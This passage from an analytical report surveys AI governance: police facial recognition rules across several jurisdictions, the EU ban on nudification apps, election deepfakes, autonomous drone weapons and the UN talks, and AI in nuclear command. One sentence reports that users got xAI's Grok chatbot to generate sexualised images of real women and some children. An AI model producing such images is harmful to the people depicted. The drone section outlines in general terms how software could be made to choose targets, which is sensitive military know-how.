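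The withdrawals cost these companies little and did not stop the police from using facial recognition. NEC, Idemia and others kept selling it, and Clearview AI, a New York start-up, offered police a database of faces it had copied from the internet. IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it first appeared. The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that in 2023 the company won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics platform that included face matching. IBM maintained that this was not general-purpose facial recognition.

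Some governments then reversed their bans on police use of facial recognition or let them expire. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval to use it, but dropped the requirement a year later. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and allowed it for investigations of violent crime in 2022, when homicides were rising. California let a three-year ban on its use in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. The bans were easiest to pass when distrust of the police was high and became harder to keep when voters worried more about crime.

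Police did not always comply with the bans that remained. In 2024 The Washington Post found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco officers made at least five such requests, though none produced a match. The newspaper found a more serious violation in New Orleans in 2025. For two years, a private network of more than 200 cameras had sent live alerts to officers' phones, although the city's rules allowed only searches for specific suspects. The police paused the alerts shortly before the newspaper published its findings.

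The journalists relied on police records and interviews, which suggests that outsiders can detect violations but usually do so late. The number they miss is hard to estimate. A city also has no authority over police forces outside its borders, so its ban is easy to get around.

As of 2026, no federal law governs police use of facial recognition. In September, members of Congress revived a bill that would require explicit congressional approval for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Federal agencies have meanwhile expanded their use of such systems. In 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people they photograph in the street.

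### Illinois and Clearview AI

The most effective American restriction on companies is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a private company to get written consent before it scans someone's face or fingerprints. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over labelling faces in users' photographs.

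Enforcement works because everyone affected can sue and lawyers can combine their claims. A million people with negligence claims could in theory seek $1 billion. Businesses complained that damages could become absurdly large, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated violations of the same kind by the same company. Government agencies and their contractors are exempt, so the law restricts social networks much more than police forces.

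Clearview AI shows how far the law can restrict a company that sells to police. The company copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks without asking the people in them. To settle an Illinois case in 2022, it agreed not to give most private businesses in the United States access to its database, and not to sell to police or other state and local agencies in Illinois for five years. In 2025 a judge approved a separate settlement that gave the people affected a claim to a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million, because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment.

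Police outside Illinois could still buy from Clearview, and many did. The settlement ended sales to private buyers, the market that mattered least to Clearview, since it had already said it was selling only to government customers.

European regulators imposed larger penalties with less effect. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview more than €90 million in total and ordered it to delete their residents' data. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that European law does not apply to it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb complained that the company was still ignoring the orders and asked Austrian prosecutors to open a criminal case against it and its managers. Illinois had an advantage because an American court could enforce its judgments against an American company.

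### The European ban and its exceptions

The AI Act bans the untargeted copying of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass a law allowing these exceptions, and each use normally needs advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The bans have applied since February 2025.

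The exceptions were a compromise between the European Parliament, which had voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live use, and national governments, which wanted to keep the technology for their police. The resulting rules restrict routine scanning of the kind London's police do, but a force that cites a serious crime can still put up cameras in a crowded square.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including that year's Budapest Pride march. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Hungarian police send images to a central institute for matching, so whether a search counts as live under the Act may depend on how quickly the institute answers. The march went ahead with a huge crowd, and the police later said they would not penalise people for attending. The threat of identification can still discourage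 protesters, even if the police never act on it.

Retrospective searches are legal under the Act but count as a high-risk use, so police would have to meet additional requirements, including getting approval for searches for a suspect within 48 hours. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

### Britain writes the rules while expanding use

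No Act of Parliament deals specifically with facial recognition in Britain, so the courts have set most of the limits. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later brought a similar case against the Met and lost in April 2026.

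The Met rewrote its policy on live facial recognition after Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo sued. The new policy allows only three uses: at crime hotspots or places where a missing person may be, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. A senior officer has to authorise each deployment and consider its effect on rights such as the freedom to protest. The High Court found in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) that these limits were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

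This was a narrower victory than the Met's announcement suggests. The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use the technology and did not argue that its use was disproportionate, so the judges did not rule on proportionality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also stresses that the narrow framing of the case left much unanswered. The lawsuits made the rules more precise but did not slow the spread of the cameras.

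Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in March 2026, and the government plans to extend it to all of them. London's Metropolitan Police has tested cameras mounted on lampposts in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them in six months and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of the year. The Home Office cites a 10.5 percent fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, but that comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall.

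In November 2026 the government promised a specific law on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, and a separate legal code for shops and other businesses. Police could use live cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This limit is weak in a city the size of London, where wanted people could be in almost any busy street. The government has not yet passed the law, but it has already invested £11 million in more vans.

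The best evidence on compliance comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, which audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Some recommendations concerned good practice rather than violations, but an average of 21 per force suggests that daily practice fell short of written policy. The forces also may not carry out every recommendation they accepted.

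### China restricts companies more than the state

China has detailed rules on facial recognition, despite its reputation for having none. Regulations in force since June 2025 require organisations to get consent in most cases and to offer anyone who refuses a face scan another way to prove their identity. They also ban facial recognition cameras in private spaces such as hotel rooms and public toilets. Organisations that store facial data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities.

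These rules respond to consumers' complaints about shops, housing estates and apps that demanded face scans, and a company that breaks them can expect a penalty. The rules do little to restrain the police, because the law permits cameras in public places when they are necessary for public security, and the state decides what is necessary. Police and security agencies also help to enforce the rules. A case like Thompson's would have little hope of success in China. Independent groups can't audit the police, so outsiders have little means of finding out whether the police follow the rules.

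In all four places, rules have restrained companies more than police. This is partly because a shop gains less from the technology than a police force that can point to hundreds of arrests, and partly because governments both write the rules and employ the police.

### A ban with few defenders

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The provisions, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, cover any system intended to make such images. They also cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without much technical work and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

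The ban is therefore clear for dedicated apps but vaguer for general products, whose providers will argue about what "adequate" means. Around the start of 2026, users got one such product, xAI's chatbot Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. But a company like xAI can comply by adding filters and keep selling its product, so the ban threatens very little of its revenue.

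Some of the lawmakers are also victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The "associated" category is broad and includes 22 members whose biography or portrait appeared on a page next to a link to a nudification app.

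The EU passed the ban as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law whose main purpose was to delay and simplify other parts of the AI Act. The law appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics, education, hiring and border control, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys were moved to August 2, 2028.

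The official reason for the delay, according to IDPC's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, was to have technical standards ready before the duties applied. This was a real problem, since companies can't easily show that they meet an unfinished standard. But the delay also saved money for thousands of companies and public bodies, many of which had asked for it. The makers of nudification apps had no comparable allies. Negotiators could therefore please industry and protect victims in the same law, at almost no cost to established companies.

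The EU's ban on AI nudifiers was easier to pass than to enforce. In an audit described in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten removed clothing from the picture, and six removed all the clothing for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box that users tick to confirm they have consent.

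The first day of a ban is early to judge it, and the research was commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, who want stricter enforcement. But the test is simple and anyone can repeat it, and the sites' operators had four months' notice. Together the sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The one site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law, so European authorities could easily act against it.

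Shultz and colleagues note that many of the other sites that host or produce such images are small and based outside the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A site with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk at most €350,000, and only if a regulator could find its owner. Some countries are also not ready to enforce the ban. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to do so.

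Regulators may do better by approaching the companies the sites depend on. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts, which are fewer and easier to find than the sites. These measures would not stop someone from altering an open-weight image model and running it at home, but they could make the tools much harder for casual users to find.

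### Election advertising

American campaigns used AI heavily in their advertising for the November 2026 midterm elections. Many ads used it only to replace stock footage, but others showed opponents saying things they had never said. In one, a Texas Senate candidate appeared to deliver an invented monologue.

Campaigns often did not disclose that they had made an ad with AI, but this did not necessarily break a rule. No federal law requires a general AI label on political ads, and state laws often cover only deceptive depictions of a candidate shortly before an election.

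Politicians' self-interest only partly explains the lack of rules. More than half of US states had passed laws on political deepfakes by 2025, often with support from both parties, and candidates have good reason to want protection from fake videos of themselves. Free speech law is a separate obstacle. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one for violating the First Amendment and the other for conflicting with a federal law that protects online platforms.

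Self-interest better explains the lack of federal rules. The Federal Election Commission, whose members come from both parties, declined in 2024 to write new rules on AI, deciding that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation was enough. Congress could require a simple label, which would raise fewer constitutional problems than a ban. But some of the politicians whose votes it needs would have to label their own ads. A misleading ad also benefits a campaign before election day, while a court may not rule on it until long afterwards.

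Compliance would be difficult to check even with a federal rule. The ads are public, but a well-made AI video can look like ordinary footage, so a regulator may need the campaign's production files to prove how the video was made. Nudification sites are easier to check because a regulator only needs to see whether the site turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude image.

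## Can autonomous weapons be limited?

Most attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are small four-rotor aircraft with a camera, a radio and an explosive charge. A pilot watches the video through goggles and steers the drone into its target. Jammers drown out the radio signal near anything valuable, and hills or buildings often block it when the drone flies low on its final approach. Both armies have therefore added software that takes over part of the pilot's job, and with a few changes the same software can also choose the target.

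### From steering to choosing

| Step | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Compares the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images, so the drone can fly without GPS | Where to fly and what to attack |
| Recognition | Marks objects in the video that look like tanks, trucks or people, with a confidence score for each | Whether a marked object is a target |
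| Final guidance | Follows an object that the pilot has picked and steers into it, even if the radio link fails | Which object to attack |
| Target selection | Picks one of the marked objects and attacks it | Which area to search and what kinds of object to look for |

Only a drone that performs the last step without a person's approval is an autonomous weapon.

In final guidance, the pilot sees a box around a vehicle and presses a button to lock on. The software then finds the vehicle in each new video frame and steers to keep it centred until the drone hits it. To let the drone choose its own target, a programmer can replace the button press with a rule, such as locking on to anything inside a certain square that the software identifies as a tank with at least 80 percent confidence. The drone's camera, recognition software, steering and appearance stay the same.

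Making this work well is harder. A reliable version has to ignore wrecks and decoys, tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, and not mistake a tractor for either. But these are problems of data and testing, and a developer can send the improved software to drones already at the front.

The computer is also easy to get. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose Chinese-made minicomputer was built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Companies also put the smaller Orin modules, which are about the size of a credit card, in delivery robots and factory cameras.

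### What drones do in combat now

Ukraine has adopted final guidance on a large scale, with a person still picking the target and the drone steering itself to it. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that self-guiding drones hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under constant manual control. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit.

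There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets in combat. Ukrainian intelligence said Russia's V2U could search for and select targets by itself. But Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as dangerous, and even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how often Russian crews use this ability. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in 2020, and that such drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a target in that mode or killed anyone.

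News reports from late 2026 also disagree. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still controlling them remotely. Both accounts could be true, because a crew can leave a drone's autonomous mode off, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it was on. NPR also cites a UN estimate that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. That figure shows how deadly drones have become but doesn't measure the effect of autonomy.

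Missiles that find their own targets predate today's AI. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service since 2005, can search an area for armoured vehicles with its own radar. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to control the strike, so the Royal Air Force ordered a version that could also follow a laser pointed at the target. A military can choose to keep a person in control of strikes, but Britain did so under its own rules and against an enemy that could not jam its weapons.

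### Who would have to give something up?

A limit on autonomous drones would have to cover a great many producers. Ukraine alone has several hundred drone makers, and hobby shops sell motors, cameras and flight controllers to anyone. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even build. A treaty would restrain these individuals and groups only if their governments enforced it.

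The military value at stake depends on which steps a rule would restrict. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 percent of the time, while the same drone with a $1,500 guidance kit hits 75 percent of the time. The kit modestly lowers the cost of each hit, from about $3,300 to $2,700, and cuts the number of drones needed from about seven to fewer than two. The reduction in flights matters more than the saving, because every flight takes up a trained pilot's time and can reveal the crew's position.

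Armies would keep these gains under a ban on autonomous target selection, because a pilot still picks the target in final guidance. The gains from letting drones choose targets too are less clear. They would probably be largest where no pilot can see the target, such as far behind the front, or where one crew launches dozens of drones at once. Armies can also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

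This uncertainty makes governments reluctant to agree to a ban. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states unsure of a new weapon's value tend to keep the option of using it. They add that many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing", which could make restraint harder even if the weapons prove less useful than expected.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Many of the weapons it handles may still leave the choice of target to a person. But Lamberth and Scharre think weapons are easier to ban before armed forces rely on them, and the command could give autonomous weapons permanent supporters inside the Pentagon.

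### Could anyone check?

Lamberth and Scharre suggest four ways to verify limits on military AI: inspect the software, restrict physical features, regulate behaviour that outsiders can observe, or control the computing hardware. Their suggestions cover military AI in general, and all four are especially difficult to apply to small drones.

Inspectors could visit a country's bases and factories and examine the code in its drones. President Zelensky said in 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones a year, but inspectors would only need to examine a random sample. The main difficulty is that the country could update the software after the inspection. The update would not even look suspicious, because drone makers constantly change their software as the enemy changes its jamming.

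Lamberth and Scharre discuss two possible remedies. A device on each weapon could alert inspectors whenever its software changes, but a harmless update just before a war could then look like a violation. Manufacturers could instead build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. This might work on an expensive missile, but a soldier could bypass the chip on a $500 drone by connecting another small computer. Inspections could also expose a weapon's weaknesses to a rival, and governments are already guarding against this. In September 2026 Turkey said at the UN that new guidelines on these weapons should not be read as requiring it to share source code, according to a United Nations transcript.

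**Restricting physical features.** Instead of regulating software, a treaty could limit physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, range or payload. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban included missiles with ordinary warheads because a nuclear missile and a conventional one can look the same. Lamberth and Scharre apply the idea to swarms of small drones that find and attack people. States could ban all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones.

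If armed drones had to weigh at least 25 kilograms, any lighter one would break the rule, whether a pilot or a program chose its target. A video of an attack or the wreckage of a drone could prove a violation without anyone reading its code, although investigators would still have to find out who had launched it. Some manufacturers would build 26-kilogram drones, but these would cost more and be easier to shoot down, so the rule would still make large swarms less practical.

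The ban would work much less well in peacetime. A soldier can turn a civilian drone into a weapon within minutes by attaching a grenade with a plastic holder, which is the main reason Vaynman and Volpe put recent drones in their dead zone. Inspectors could close factories that make purpose-built attack drones, but a country would keep its civilian drones and grenades and could combine them on the first day of a war.

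The larger problem is that this ban would also take away drones with human pilots. Ukrainian officials credit drones with well over half of Russia's battlefield losses. Ukraine has fewer soldiers and less artillery than Russia, and it would have to give up its most effective weapon to prevent a use of AI that is still rare. A ban on only autonomous drones would barely weaken Ukraine today, but nobody could verify it, which is the problem the broader ban solves.

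Fear of retaliation might still sustain such a ban, as it did with gas in the Second World War, since each side could resume drone attacks within days if the other cheated. But armies had little to gain from gas, while Ukrainian and Russian commanders use drones every day because they work.

**Regulating observable behaviour.** States could set rules for how autonomous systems act and leave the programming to each country. Lamberth and Scharre have in mind cases such as armed robotic ships that meet at sea, where other crews can watch how they behave. But a small drone's attack and the damage it leaves look much the same whether a pilot or software chose the target. Investigators might recover the drone's memory, but the explosion often destroys it.

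Rules about place or type of target are also hard to verify. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. An observer could establish that a drone had killed someone in a town, but not that the drone had picked the victim by itself. Attacks that continued deep inside a jammed area would suggest that the drone was acting autonomously, though its pilot might have locked on to the target before losing contact.

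**Controlling the hardware.** Governments can restrict large AI models by controlling the chips needed to train them, but the recognition software in a drone is tiny by comparison. YOLOv8n, a small network that anyone can download, needs about 8.7 billion operations to process one image. Suppose a developer trains it on 118,000 images, the size of a standard public collection, and shows it each image 500 times. Learning from an image takes roughly three times as many operations as processing it, so the total is

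118,000 × 500 × 3 × 8.7 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The European threshold for large models is more than six million times higher. A single H100 chip could finish the computation in about an hour at 40 percent of its peak speed, or in less than a day at a tenth of that rate.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that chip controls can work despite some smuggling when a violator needs thousands of chips in one place. A drone needs only one chip, of a type also used in civilian products. Russia's V2U drone reportedly carried American computing hardware despite years of sanctions.

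### What wording can and cannot do

Even without good verification, clear wording helps armies know what they have agreed to and makes violations harder to excuse. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. German troops sidestepped it at Ypres by releasing gas from canisters instead of firing it in projectiles. Six months earlier, in October 1914, German guns had fired shells that contained both an irritant chemical and metal balls. Since the balls could also wound people, gas was arguably not the shells' sole object.

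The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several, so a government can't escape the ban by giving the laser another use. The protocol also sets no limit on a laser's power, so better lasers don't make it out of date. Lamberth and Scharre regard this approach as a way to avoid predicting how a technology will develop.

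The ban on blinding lasers probably succeeded not only because of its wording, but also because the weapons struck people as especially cruel and armies had not come to depend on them. The same wording would be weak for drones, because a manufacturer could say its drone was designed for a human pilot, with autonomous attack as a backup in case of jamming.

In September 2026 a group of government experts at the UN took the opposite approach, agreeing on a definition that depends on what a system "is capable of", as the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained before the adoption. The group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. An earlier version of the definition, in GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those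 tasks.

In den Bosch also explained how much a person has to decide before a weapon falls outside the definition. If the planners of an attack have identified a particular formation of vehicles, that counts as a specific group of targets. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, it still counts as autonomous. On this reading, a drone following a truck that its pilot has picked would probably fall outside the definition, while the V2U would fall inside it if Ukraine's description is correct.

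Calling autonomous targeting a backup doesn't exempt a weapon from the definition, but software updates make the definition hard to apply. A drone that can't choose targets one day may be able to the next, after an update. If "capable" includes abilities that an update could add, the definition covers almost any modern drone with a camera and a computer. If it includes only abilities the installed software provides, someone has to inspect that software.

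The states have not settled what human control requires either. The draft they discussed in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as bdnews24 (2026) reported. Almost any army can accept this phrase, because each army can decide for itself what the context requires. Turkey stated in September that the agreed text should not be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon. Russia wants each state to decide what form control should take. A pilot who approves every target and an officer who approves a 12-hour search of a whole district could both claim to exercise human control.

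### The Geneva conference

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its nonbinding report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the report contains the definition, confirms that the laws of war apply and requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with them. It also includes measures to reduce risks and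 keep people accountable.

Delegations weakened the text to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted that the text no longer included ethical considerations or practical guidance on human control. But the United States praised the definition as flexible and clear.

The parties then had to decide what to do with the text at their review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21. Support for negotiating on the basis of the draft had grown. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 parties to the convention. During the conference, the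 coalition counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement.

The opponents included several of the countries with the most advanced weapons. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

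The supporters disagreed about what form an agreement should take. France called for a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. In the final hours Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat said. Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

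The parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Thöni expects the work to identify which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate.

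*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which Switzerland's foreign ministry described the decision as a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ministry is right that the parties have moved from drafting possible elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. But the compromise did not change what the campaigners are complaining about, which is that Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Neither country will have an obvious reason to be more willing to accept one by then, unless the war in Ukraine or their own experience with these weapons changes their minds.

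### The case for binding rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted binding rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported its call. Its main argument is moral. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that an algorithm should not make essentially life-and-death decisions, and that better technology can't fix this. By this argument, a drone that decided whom to kill would be unacceptable even if it made fewer mistakes than a human pilot.

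At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. This is plausible in principle, because software does not panic or seek revenge, but Russia offered no evidence from the battlefield. A reliable test would compare autonomous and piloted attacks under similar conditions, and no army has published one. Such a test might settle whether these weapons kill fewer civilians, but it would not address the Red Cross's moral objection.

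The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Hinds argues that a commander must remain accountable for violations because nobody can hold a machine accountable. Opponents of a treaty can agree but reply that existing law already makes commanders responsible, so no new rule is needed. The difficult case is an attack the commander did not intend and could not reasonably have foreseen, such as a drone mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a court might find nobody guilty. A rule requiring commanders to limit the area, duration and types of target would at least make it easier to show that a commander had been reckless.

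The risk that a rival might cheat gives military planners another reason to keep their options open. An army that complied could be unable to operate under jamming while its enemy's drones kept attacking. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that countries mostly kept to the laws of war when their enemies did. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that fear of retaliation matters more than a treaty's legal status. This weakens both the case for insisting on a binding treaty and the objection that informal guidelines would be useless.

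### Landmines and cluster bombs

Campaigners can reply that some bans have worked without inspectors. The 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster-munition treaty require members to report on the destruction of their stockpiles, but neither provides for routine inspections. More than 160 countries have joined the landmine treaty and destroyed over 55 million mines. Lamberth and Scharre count both bans as successes.

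Supporters of both treaties also avoided the problem of consensus by negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where talks had produced too little, and by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons and three voted against. But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, has warned against moving the talks elsewhere, as have India and South Korea.

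The comparison is weaker on verification. A mine stays in the ground, where a deminer can find it and often identify who made it. An unexploded bomblet can also show what type of weapon an army used. Journalists and aid workers could therefore do some of the inspectors' work. They can also photograph the remains of a drone, but these rarely show whether a person or software chose the target. A government can burn a stockpile of mines in front of cameras, but it can't prove in the same way that it has deleted every copy of a program.

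A treaty without the major powers could still stigmatise autonomous weapons and discourage companies from making them. The ban on landmines made them unacceptable even to some governments that never joined, and Lamberth and Scharre think it helped bring about the ban on cluster munitions. But the first countries to join would probably be those with the least use for autonomous weapons.

Some members have also left these treaties when they felt threatened. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster-munition ban in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders. Ukraine, which Russia had already invaded, announced that it was suspending its participation. The same countries are now buying or building large numbers of drones.

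## Are some military uses easier to limit than others?

Small attack drones are hard to govern, but other military uses of AI differ in who owns the systems and what evidence they leave. Only the nine countries with nuclear weapons could let a computer launch them. Autonomous ships operate in the open, where other crews can film them, but targeting software and hacking tools run on computers that no outsider sees.

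### Nuclear launch decisions

A nuclear-armed state has to detect an attack, judge whether the warning is real, draw up possible responses, choose one and send the order. Computers have long helped with detection. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to spot and track possible missile launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify the information.

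Governments have their own reasons to let a person decide how to respond to an apparent attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

Even much better software would be dangerous if it controlled nuclear launches. Suppose a program assesses the evidence once an hour and wrongly detects an attack once in a million assessments. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 0.9 percent a year and 23 percent over 30 years. Developers would also struggle to show that the error rate was that low. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that there is little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command,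 so a system that does well in simulations may fail in real operations.

Fear of a surprise attack creates the opposite temptation, because a first strike might kill a country's leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case. Once the leadership switched it on, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the military high command. It then passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, so people still had to take the last step.

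Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months before that, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The Biden-Xi statement did not provide for inspections or define "control". Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) values it mainly as evidence that major powers could agree on the subject at all.

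Britain, France and the United States had already gone further in a joint 2022 working paper, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. That would include much of the early-warning work, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, lists the paper among the few state initiatives in this area.

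In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to widen the commitment with a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this. The resolution passed 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text omitted AI's potential benefits. Russia considered the discussion premature because the nuclear states had not yet held it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems.

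These votes don't mean that any government wants a computer to launch its missiles. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states were guarding against the expectations that even a nonbinding resolution can create. The American, British and French objection also suggests that these countries want to use AI elsewhere in their command systems.

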